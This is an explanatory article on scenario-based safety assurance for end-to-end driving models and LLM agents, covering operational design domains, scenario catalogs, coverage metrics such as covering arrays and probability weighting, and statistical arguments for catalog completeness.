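# Scenario coverage arguments for end-to-end driving models and LLM agents

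## What a scenario coverage argument claims

Scenario-based assurance is a way of arguing that an automated system is safe to use. Developers describe the conditions in which the system will work, list the situations it may encounter there, test it in a selection of them, and infer from the passes that the system is safe throughout those conditions. The method comes from automated driving, where a situation might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus or a car cutting in on a motorway. Developers of AI agents that work on computers can likewise test only a small part of what their systems will encounter.

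### The systems under test

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving systems as a chain of modules. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where the vehicles and people will go, a planning module selects a path, and a control module converts the path into steering and braking. Each module has its own technical objective, so engineers can examine it separately and often trace a failure to one module. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving, locates the weakness of this design in the connections between modules. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the simplified description passed to the planner may lack information that was in the sensor data.

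An end-to-end driving model is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or controls. The earliest ones mapped a camera image straight to a steering command. Many recent ones keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye representation of the surroundings, but Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training couples the parts to the final driving behavior. Much of that training is imitation of recorded human driving. Developers typically write no separate rule for another vehicle cutting in, so the car's response comes from training.

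An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, and ordinary software runs it in a loop. At each step, the model outputs a command, such as a database query or a file edit, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. To move a customer's flight, an agent might look up the booking, read the fare rules, search for seats and issue a new ticket. The situation it faces at each step depends on its earlier actions, as it does for a car in traffic.

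### Why developers test by scenario

Manufacturers of driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge, have shown safety by driving many kilometers on test grounds and public roads. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged this too expensive for higher levels of automation. Serious crashes are rare, so a system must be driven very far to show that it has few of them. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites estimates of about 11 billion miles for a demonstration at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at an average of 30 miles an hour would need about 42 years, and the developers would have to repeat the test after modifying the system.

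Most of those miles would also be uneventful. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) points out that scenario tests can leave out the long stretches in which nothing critical happens. However, the developers must then choose the catalog of scenarios themselves. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also objects to counting miles because a longer drive makes the car more likely to meet varied conditions but doesn't guarantee that it has met all the factors that could cause harm.

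Road testing and scenario-based testing both expose the car to scenarios, but they select them differently. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) treats driven miles as a random sequence of scenarios, each occurring as often as it does in real traffic. It compares road testing to random testing of software, and scenario-based testing to dividing a program's possible inputs into classes and trying some from each. A scenario test puts the car directly into a situation that may be very rare, and the developers need another source to know how rare it is.

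### From an operational design domain to a single test

A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. An ODD might be motorways with separated carriageways, in daylight and light rain, at up to 60 km/h. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), the most widely adopted model for describing an ODD has six layers: the shape of the road; its signs, barriers and traffic rules; temporary changes such as roadworks; moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians; conditions such as weather and light; and digital information. Everyday words are often too imprecise to describe an ODD. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives the example of rain, which matters to an automated car because of its physical effects, such as a weaker sensor signal or less tire grip.

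A scenario is a described course of events that the system may face. Experts discussing hazards want descriptions in natural language, while test software needs exact numbers. To meet both needs, Menzel and colleagues defined three levels of description: functional (in words), logical, and concrete (with every value fixed). There is now a fourth level between functional and logical, called the abstract scenario. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) traces the first definition of this level in words to 2021 and connects the need for it with the complexity of urban driving.

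The cut-in shows how the levels relate. Take a lane-keeping system that drives a car on motorways at up to 60 km/h.

A functional scenario describes the event in ordinary language, which people can discuss but a computer can't run. For example, UNECE, the United Nations commission that publishes the regulation for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), says that in a cut-in "the 'other vehicle' suddenly merges in front of the ALKS vehicle".

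An abstract scenario expresses the event as formal constraints. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses conditions close to this form to pick cut-ins out of recorded traffic. The other vehicle must be slower than the automated car and within 100 meters of it along the road. Its sideways speed must rise from zero and return to zero, and during that movement it must pass from the adjacent lane into the automated car's lane. No third vehicle may be between them. Anything the constraints leave open may vary, so one abstract scenario includes a great many possible courses of events.

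A logical scenario describes a type of situation by giving a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. The ranges below are those the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives for simulated cut-in tests. The speeds in the last column, 60 km/h for the automated car and 30 km/h for the other car, also come from its document. The gap and sideways speed in that column were added here to complete the example.

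| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed of the automated car | 20 to 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Amount by which the other car is slower | 0 to 40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Initial gap along the road | 0 to 60 m | 40 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | above 0, up to 3.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The road is always straight and level, with good grip and two lanes, each 3.5 meters wide. In the concrete scenario, the automated car approaches the other at about 8.3 meters per second and would close the gap in 4.8 seconds if neither car changed speed.

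Developers can take such ranges from recorded traffic. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used motorway recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles and treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car. The search found 2,992 cut-ins, but only 362 remained after the researchers required the vehicle cutting in to travel at less than 95% of the other vehicle's speed and leave a headway of less than two seconds. The parameters may also depend on one another. In the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's data, the speed difference was correlated with the gap, but the sideways speed had little connection with either. A logical scenario can therefore include probabilities and correlations as well as ranges.

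One logical scenario can yield any number of concrete ones. Before testers remove the physically impossible combinations, the example above gives 1,050 with steps of 10 km/h for both speed parameters, 10 meters for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the sideways speed, and 12,636 if every step is halved. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that a concrete scenario leaves the behavior of the car under test unspecified, so it doesn't fix the outcome. Testers turn it into a test case by adding the behavior they expect. In a cut-in, they might expect the car to avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided, which is the benchmark in the UN regulation.

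### The argument in steps

The argument starts from a description of the ODD. The developers use this description to derive a scenario catalog, the finite set of scenarios from which they will draw their tests. They may build the catalog from traffic recordings and accident records, from expert knowledge, or by combining basic elements. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, for example, combines road types, maneuvers of the automated car, and positions and movements of a surrounding vehicle. Dropping the combinations that cannot occur leaves 58 scenarios for interactions between two vehicles, including the cut-in on a plain stretch of road (number 4).

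Next, the developers test each part of the catalog by choosing concrete scenarios from every logical scenario and assigning them to simulation, a proving ground or the public road. They can sample some parts of a logical scenario more densely than others. For cut-ins, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association places tests at the smallest gap at which a careful driver could still avoid a collision, and at gaps 1, 2, 10 and 30 meters longer.

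The developers then show coverage, the share of a defined set of scenarios, parameter bins or combinations that the tests have exercised. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes an assessment process that requires checking both that the car responded appropriately in every test scenario and that the scenarios cover the ODD sufficiently. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case concludes that the system operates with acceptable risk across the whole ODD.

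Much of this procedure was developed in PEGASUS, a publicly funded German research project that focused on motorway driving. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarizes the PEGASUS method in five steps, from turning traffic data and expert knowledge into logical scenarios to comparing the test evidence with safety claims fixed in advance. A successor project, VV Methods (VVM), extended the approach to cities. Its *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (2024) proposes mapping an infinite space of traffic situations onto a large but finite set of logical scenarios that represent the ODD. Scenario-based evaluation is also part of international standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 34502 provides guidance for evaluating automated driving systems on limited-access highways during product development.

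### The five premises

A coverage figure does not by itself establish that a system is safe. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that scenario-based testing is only as effective as the arguments behind each of its steps. Five premises connect the passed tests with the conclusion about the ODD.

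1. The catalog is complete. Completeness means that the defined set contains everything relevant that can happen in the ODD. It differs from coverage, which compares the tests with the catalog and leaves open how the catalog compares with the road. If motorcycles pass between lanes in the ODD and no scenario describes this, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including it. The VV Methods project claims a "sufficiently complete" model of the ODD, and backs the claim with a validation step meant to show that no unknown scenario turns up.

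2. Tested cases speak for untested cases of the same class. After the car passes the cut-in with a gap of 40 meters, the developers assume that it would also pass at 41 meters, or with a gray van in place of a red car. Zhao and colleagues identify the assumption underneath: failures cluster in certain parts of the space of scenarios, so that a few well-chosen tests can find them. A set of scenarios in which the system fails for the same reason is a failure region, and the premise requires that no such region lies undetected between the tested points.

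3. The frequency of each class in use is known. The probability with which each scenario occurs in real use is the operational profile. Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate risk by multiplying how often a scenario occurs, how likely a crash is when it does and how bad the crash would be, and then adding up the products over all scenarios in the ODD. Suppose a car fails in one cut-in out of 1,000. With two cut-ins an hour, that means a failure about every 500 hours of driving; with one a week, it means a failure about every 19 years.

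4. The system behaves in the test as it would in use. Most scenario tests run in simulation, where software imitates the sensors, the vehicle and the other drivers. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want evidence for the accuracy of these models included in the safety case. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association asks for an error in the safe direction: in comparison tests, the real car must finish with a larger gap to the other vehicle than the simulated car does. For an LLM agent, the imitation might be a mock website or a simulated customer.

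5. The system tested is the system deployed. A manufacturer can change a car's software over the air after approval, and Op den Camp and de Gelder look to monitoring in service to follow the system's safety through such updates. An agent's developer can replace the language model, reword its standing instructions or connect a new tool. The premise requires that the test results still apply to the version in use, either because nothing relevant has changed or because the developers have repeated the tests that the change affects.

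## How coverage is measured

Coverage is the share of a set of scenarios that the tests include. The developers choose that set, so two teams can run identical tests and report very different percentages.

No coverage metric has become standard. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options for SUNRISE, a European research project on assessing automated cars. It sorts metrics by two conditions from earlier work. A metric should give a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometers driven fails the first condition because it has no upper limit. The number of distinct maneuver sequences in recorded traffic also fails it, because developers can only estimate how many remain unseen. Another metric surrounds each recorded scenario with an ellipsoid in parameter space and compares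 the space filled so far with an estimate of the space that could be filled. It gives a percentage, but reaching 100% would take infinite data. The metrics described below can reach 100% because developers fix the set to be covered in advance.

### Bins and combinations of bins

The simplest metric measures coverage of one parameter at a time. Developers divide the parameter's range into intervals, called bins, and calculate the share of bins that contain at least one test. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for five parameters that influence the risk of a collision and weights each one by its importance. Its 1,000 or more scenarios reached all eight bins for the angle of approach, which is 100% coverage of that parameter.

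Here 100% means that every interval of the parameter occurred in some test. It does not show which intervals of different parameters occurred together. In the cut-in, the tests could include every speed and every gap without ever combining a high speed with a short gap.

If a logical scenario has ten parameters, each divided into eight bins, eight tests are enough for 100% coverage of every parameter. The first test sets every parameter to its first bin, the second sets every parameter to its second bin, and so on. However, there are 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible combinations of bins, and running them all at one simulated test per second would take 34 years. Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations by its number of bins, which engineers call combinatorial explosion.

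Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between these extremes. Developers choose a small number t and look at every set of t parameters. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines total t-way coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations of values that appear in the test set. At 100%, the test set includes every valid combination of bins for every set of t parameters.

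A list of tests that achieves this is a covering array. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four inputs that each have two values. The inputs could be rain, darkness, roadworks and a pedestrian, each present or absent. One test has none of them, and four more tests each leave out exactly one. For any two conditions, these five tests include both present, both absent, and each present without the other. They leave 11 of the 16 combinations of all four conditions untested.

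In the ten-parameter example, there are 120 ways to choose three parameters, and each choice has 8³ = 512 combinations of bins, which makes 61,440 three-way combinations. One test covers 120 of them, so full coverage needs at least 512 tests. 512 tests are enough if they never repeat a three-way combination. Such a list of tests is an orthogonal array, and Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues point out that it has the smallest possible number of tests.

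For ten parameters with eight bins each, 512 tests can cover every three-way combination exactly once. Each parameter's bins are labelled with the elements of a finite field, a set of eight numbers that can be added, multiplied and divided without leaving the set. Each choice of three elements a, b and c gives one test. The first eight parameters take the values a + bx + cx², with a different element x for each parameter, and the last two take the values b and c. Any three of the ten values determine a, b and c, so each three-way combination occurs in exactly one test.

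The table compares the two sets of tests.

| Parameters taken together | Combinations to cover | Coverage with 8 tests | Coverage with 512 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2,880 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 61,440 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 860,160 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 8,257,536 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.0000007% | 0.00005% |

Whether 512 tests are enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing two-way to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. It describes covering arrays as a good fit for testing neural networks that detect objects, but notes that a fault may need more than t parameters to coincide. The 90% figure comes from software in general, and a trained network may fail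 differently.

Developers also use the metric to generate tests. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that selects each new driving scenario to cover as many new combinations as possible, excluding impossible ones such as a left turn on a straight road. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the tool found many failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

The score also depends on how developers choose the parameters and bins, even when the car and the tests stay the same. In the ten-parameter example, halving the width of every bin lowers three-way coverage by the same 512 tests from 100% to 12.5%. Keeping the eight bins but adding an eleventh parameter, such as the height of the sun, lowers coverage to 76% if all the tests had the sun in the same bin. Developers can also raise a low score by merging bins or dropping a parameter.

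*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a tradeoff in choosing bin width, in which finer bins require more tests and coarser bins cover less of the parameter space. It also notes that any division into bins assumes that the properties of interest, such as the paths of the vehicles, change smoothly from one step to the next. A car violates this assumption if it brakes for gaps of 40 and 50 meters but not for a gap of 45 meters.

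### Volume and probability

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) measures coverage as a ratio of volumes. The denominator is the volume of the scenario space, which contains every combination of possible parameter values in the ODD. This volume is the product of the lengths of all the continuous ranges and the number of combinations of any discrete parameters.

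A single test is a point in this space and has no volume of its own. The people verifying the system therefore decide how far each parameter may differ from the tested value before the result no longer counts. The test then represents a block of that size:

coverage = verified volume / total volume

tests needed = total volume / volume of one block, rounded up

The four parameters of the simulated cut-in from the previous section have ranges of 40 km/h, 40 km/h, 60 meters and 3 m/s, so the parameter space has a volume of 288,000. Suppose each test covers values within 5 km/h, 5 km/h, 5 meters and 0.25 m/s of its own. It then covers a block with a volume of 10 × 10 × 10 × 0.5 = 500, so 576 evenly spaced tests cover the whole space. Halving all four tolerances raises the number of tests to 9,216.

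This ratio depends on how the system performs, whereas a bin counts as covered even if the car crashed there. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues count a block as verified only when at least one test in it has ended safely. Some blocks may contain situations where no car could avoid a crash, such as an obstacle appearing too close, and these must be confirmed separately. Engineers can also verify a region with a mathematical proof, for example by calculating every state that a modeled car could reach and checking that none is a collision. A proof covers the region without sampling it, but it applies to the real car only as far as the model is accurate.

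Equal volumes count equally in this ratio, however often they occur in traffic. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, weight coverage by probability instead. They start with a probability density for each parameter, which may come from recorded traffic, and let each test value represent a section of the range. The value's contribution is the area under the density curve over that section:

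contribution = P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫ f(x) dx, from a to b

When a test covers the section of a parameter's range from a to b, its contribution to coverage is the probability that the parameter falls between a and b in real traffic. The contributions of the parameter values determine the contribution of each concrete scenario. The concrete scenarios' contributions add up to coverage of the logical scenario and then of the operational design domain (ODD). At 100% coverage, the tested sections together include everything to which the distribution gives any probability.

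Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest a possible coverage threshold of 99.73%, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. At that threshold, a car that meets two cut-ins an hour would meet an uncovered one about every 185 hours. The uncovered cases lie where the probability density is low, and for cut-ins these could include the shortest gaps.

A developer could still reach 100% with a single test by letting it represent the whole range. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore also limit the variance within each section, which measures how far real values spread around the tested value. A parameter's total variance is the sum of the variance within sections and the variance between them. They use a clustering algorithm to choose test values that keep the variance within sections small. In their illustration, one manufacturer claims total coverage after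 coarse testing and another claims nearly total coverage after much finer testing, so comparing only the percentages would favor the manufacturer that knows less about its car.

The weights are only as accurate as the distributions. The variance calculation also treats the parameters as independent, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association found that the speed difference and the gap were correlated in the cut-ins it studied.

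### Trees and graphs of scene features

Parameters describe variation within one type of scenario. To measure coverage across types, researchers record which features are present in a scene and how they relate.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines each feature of a drive with a logical formula. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if the road is part of a junction for at least 80% of the recorded moments. The paper arranges the features in a tree so that each appears only where it is possible. A lane change, for instance, appears only under roads with several lanes. Each combination the tree allows is a scenario class, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number allowed. If a car at a T-junction can turn left or go straight, with or without oncoming traffic and with or without a pedestrian crossing,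 there are eight classes, and one recorded drive through the junction covers 12.5% of them.

The method was tried on 100 five-minute runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with random maps, weather and times of day. Treating each vehicle in turn as the car of interest produced 113,767 segments of driving, or 1,104 hours. Coverage was then calculated for the whole tree and for selected parts of it.

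| Features counted | Scenario classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs, with other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

All six figures come from the same driving. More driving would probably raise the low figures only slowly, because the segments are spread very unevenly across the classes. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads and signs with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for 85,120 of the segments. The list of missing combinations may be more useful to a tester than the percentage. For example, overtaking never occurred together with a red light, so a tester could add that case.

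*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that the car industry widely uses a tree-based method to choose test cases, but argues that a complex ODD needs more general structures than trees. A graph is one such structure. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), each node is a road user, and the edges record who is following, beside or traveling opposite whom. A graph can therefore describe any number of road users.

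Mühlenstädt and Bause drew 18 small graphs by hand for common traffic situations, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection. They searched for these patterns within 17,000 larger scenes recorded in US cities, from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset, and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA. Node coverage, which measures how much of the traffic the 18 patterns account for, was 62%. The simulated data also had gaps, with a vehicle ahead leaving the lane at an intersection in only 0.3% of the CARLA scenes, compared with 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes.

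They also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together in an abstract space, so no one has to draw patterns by hand. Testers can then search for recorded scenes with no close simulated counterpart. To calculate a coverage percentage, someone must still decide how close two scenes must be to count as a match.

### Covering the ODD and covering the data

A catalog built from recorded traffic can miss situations in two ways. The recordings may lack part of the ODD, or they may contain a situation that no scenario describes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes separate metrics for these problems. One measures how well the scenarios cover the ODD, and the others measure how well they cover the driving data they came from. All of them assess the collection of scenarios before anyone has tested a car.

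To measure coverage of the ODD, they attach tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "accelerating", and count how often each tag occurs in each scenario category:

tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and the sum runs over every pair of a tag and a category. The developers choose n, the number of scenarios they want for each pair. Scenarios beyond n do not increase coverage, so a common pair cannot compensate for a rare one. At 100% coverage, every tag occurs at least n times in every category.

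For coverage of the data, one metric uses time:

time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of recorded moments)

M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t. With n = 1, the result is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. A second metric is the share of relevant road users that take part in at least one scenario, where the developers define "relevant", for instance as coming within a certain distance. A third, stricter metric calculates the share of each relevant road user's relevant moments spent in a scenario, then averages these shares across all relevant road users.

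De Gelder and colleagues applied the metrics to highD, a set of drone recordings from six locations on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, which gave over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The largest category, following a vehicle at steady speed, had 102,308 scenarios, and the smallest, merging between two vehicles in an occupied lane, had 819.

Tag coverage was 100% for n = 10 with all 18 tags. The rarest pair had 12 examples, in which the automated car changed lanes with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while another vehicle moved to the right. For n = 100, coverage stayed at 100% only for a smaller selection of tags, including cars, trucks and vehicles that were much faster or slower. All 18 tags described the type, position or motion of surrounding vehicles. None referred to weather, light or road layout, so the 100% figure doesn't measure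 coverage of rain or darkness.

Time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted any of the ten categories. Adding one category, "ego vehicle (the car under test) has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a catalog with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100% while missing important details.

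Coverage of road users reached 100% only for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 meters. It was incomplete at 15 meters because, in dense traffic, that range can include the second vehicle ahead, which had no main role in any category. Coverage fell further when the researchers included neighboring lanes or vehicles behind. The stricter metric gave nearly the same results for vehicles ahead in the same lane and generally slightly lower ones elsewhere.

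Errors in the software that extracts scenarios can distort these scores, since false detections raise coverage of the data and missed scenarios lower it. The two aims also conflict, because covering more of the data may require many narrow categories, and each one makes it harder to find n examples of every tag. De Gelder and colleagues add that a score of 100% is sometimes unnecessary, since some pairs hardly occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road. They leave it to future work to determine what score is sufficient.

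### Reducing the set: an example from aviation

If full coverage needs too many tests, developers can try to show that some combinations of conditions don't need testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires applicants seeking approval for a machine-learning component to show that their verification covers the whole operational design domain (ODD). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating this coverage. The method divides every parameter into bins, forms all the combinations, removes those that are impossible or harmless, and requires at least one data point in each remaining combination.

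One example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the system's previous advice (9 values). Together they give 55,296,000 combinations.

The researchers first reduced two variables to a single bin each. They left out the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft, and the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. This left 192,000 combinations.

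They then applied two physical constraints. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet in the time available. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute and a conflict threshold of 100 feet, the largest relevant difference after t seconds is

h = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × t / 60) feet

With 6 seconds left, for example, a difference of more than 420 feet is safe to ignore. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range of 1,500 feet matters. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two constraints reduced the number of combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

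Existing simulation data, with 1.97 million rows, covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the reduction, it covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the reduction removed 69% of the covered combinations but 60% of all combinations. Stefani and colleagues had not designed the earlier simulations for coverage. They value the method mainly because it lists untested combinations, which engineers can use to create new scenarios.

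They say the 60% cut preserves every safety-relevant combination. This is true of the altitude limit if the other aircraft stays level, as they assume, but the limit must be wider if that aircraft can also climb or descend. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is harder to justify when testing the advice itself, because bad advice could turn one aircraft back toward the other. An earlier decision to drop two variables produced by far the largest reduction, 99.7%.

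Stefani and colleagues also state two limits of every metric based on scenario descriptions. First, a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls in it, whether or not the model behaved correctly. Second, these metrics measure coverage of the input parameters, but a neural network responds to its own internal representation of them. It may represent inputs with different meanings almost identically, or respond very differently to neighboring inputs. Some researchers therefore measure coverage inside the network, for instance as the share of neurons that the tests activate.

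For a car that drives from camera images, the parameters describe only a small part of the input. Two cut-ins with the same speeds, gap and sideways speed fall into the same bin even if the car faces a low sun in only one of them. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues give the example of the color of the vehicle ahead, which a scenario description must include if the system's response depends on it and can otherwise leave out. The developers of a learned model may not know whether the response depends on color.

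## Whether a scenario catalog can be complete

No list can contain every concrete scenario, so the premise that a catalog is complete is about types of scenario. Developers can support this premise statistically, by checking whether new types still appear in recorded traffic. They can also argue that their way of dividing up traffic leaves nothing out.

### Collecting every type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat completeness as a case of the coupon collector's problem. In a familiar version of the problem, someone buys football cards one at a time and wants to know how many it takes to get every player. Here each recorded scenario is a card and its type, such as a lane change, is the player. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all scenarios, the expected number of recorded scenarios needed to see every type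 is

E(X) = ∫ [1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, from 0 to ∞

Common scenario types turn up quickly, so the rarest ones largely determine how many observations are needed to see every type. Hauer and colleagues wanted the number of observations that gives a 95% or 99% chance of seeing them all. There is no simple formula for this number, so they estimated it by simulating the collection many times.

Unlike a card collector, a developer doesn't know how many scenario types exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical type that nobody has recorded, give it a probability, p_new, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. They then calculate how many scenarios it would take to see every type, including the hypothetical one. Developers who have recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type can stop collecting.

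The researchers tried this on four distributions of scenario types. The table shows how many recorded scenarios each one requires for 95% confidence.

| Driving task | Known types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early in data collection | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, later | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, early in data collection | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
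| City, later | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these numbers are close to 3/p_new. The chance that a type with probability p is missing from n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the known types are found early in the collection and their number hardly matters. The larger city distribution differs because 15 of its types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so they take longer to find than a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.001. The two motorway figures in the last column are about 11% higher than 3/p_new, and the known types are too common to explain the difference.

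The larger motorway distribution represents 50,000 recorded scenarios. Ruling out a scenario type with a probability of 0.0001 at 99% confidence takes 46,561 scenarios, so the data are sufficient. Ruling out one with a probability of 0.00001 takes 512,982, so the developers would have to record more. A type that rare still matters for a large fleet because 1,000 cars that each meet 100 scenarios a day would together meet it about once a day.

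The confidence level applies to one hypothetical type. If there are 100 unrecorded types, each with a probability of 0.0001, a sample of 50,000 scenarios has a better than 99% chance of containing any particular type, but a 49% chance of missing at least one of the 100.

Three of the four distributions are invented. The small city distribution comes from US driving data, but its creators defined the six types by hand and assigned all the data to them, so no new type could have appeared. Hauer and colleagues also say that p_new is difficult to choose in advance, and that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

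The calculation also assumes that scenarios occur independently. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives examples of unusual events that affect many cars at once, such as floods, wildfires and Halloween costumes. A fleet that records traffic only from January to September will miss Halloween, however many scenarios it collects.

### Finer categories need more data

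A developer can make a catalog easier to complete by defining broader types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, using highD, the German motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues also used. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories at three catalog sizes, then calculated how many scenarios each catalog requires for 95% confidence.

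| Categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 training scenarios would be enough to call the smallest catalog complete at p_new = 0.001, but not the other two. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the number of types doesn't matter, although Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction. Dividing the same traffic more finely creates rarer categories, and once some are rarer than the hypothetical type, they determine how much data is needed. In the last column, the hypothetical type is the rarest again, so the three catalogs need nearly the same amount.

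Broad categories may group scenes that differ in important ways. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing the best number of categories. They also balanced the data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes were about equally common. The probabilities in their calculation therefore do not match those of a real motorway, where cars mostly stay in their lanes.

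### Estimating the probability of the unseen

Developers can avoid guessing p_new by estimating the total probability of the types they haven't seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the missing probability mass. Using each known type's observed frequency as its probability would leave no probability for unseen types.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a better estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It uses only the number of types that have occurred exactly once, f₁, and the total number of observations, n:

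estimated probability that the next scenario is of an unseen type = f₁ / n

This works because each recorded scenario can be tested against the rest of the data. A scenario whose type occurred only once would have been new to the rest. Testing every scenario this way finds f₁ new ones in n trials.

Suppose that a few common types account for 99.9% of traffic. The other 0.1% consists of 1,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in a million. After a million recorded scenarios, the chance that a particular rare type is still missing is

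(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.368

About 368 of the 1,000 types therefore remain unseen, with a total probability of 0.000368. The developers don't know this, but they can estimate that probability by counting the types they have seen exactly once. There will be about 368 of those too, so the estimate is 368 / 1,000,000 = 0.000368, which matches the true probability. The car would meet an unfamiliar type about once in 2,700 scenarios.

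Three million scenarios are enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, a single unseen type with a probability of one in a million. But if there are 1,000 such types, about 50 would still be missing after three million scenarios. By the coupon collector's calculation, a 95% chance of having seen all 1,000 requires nearly ten million.

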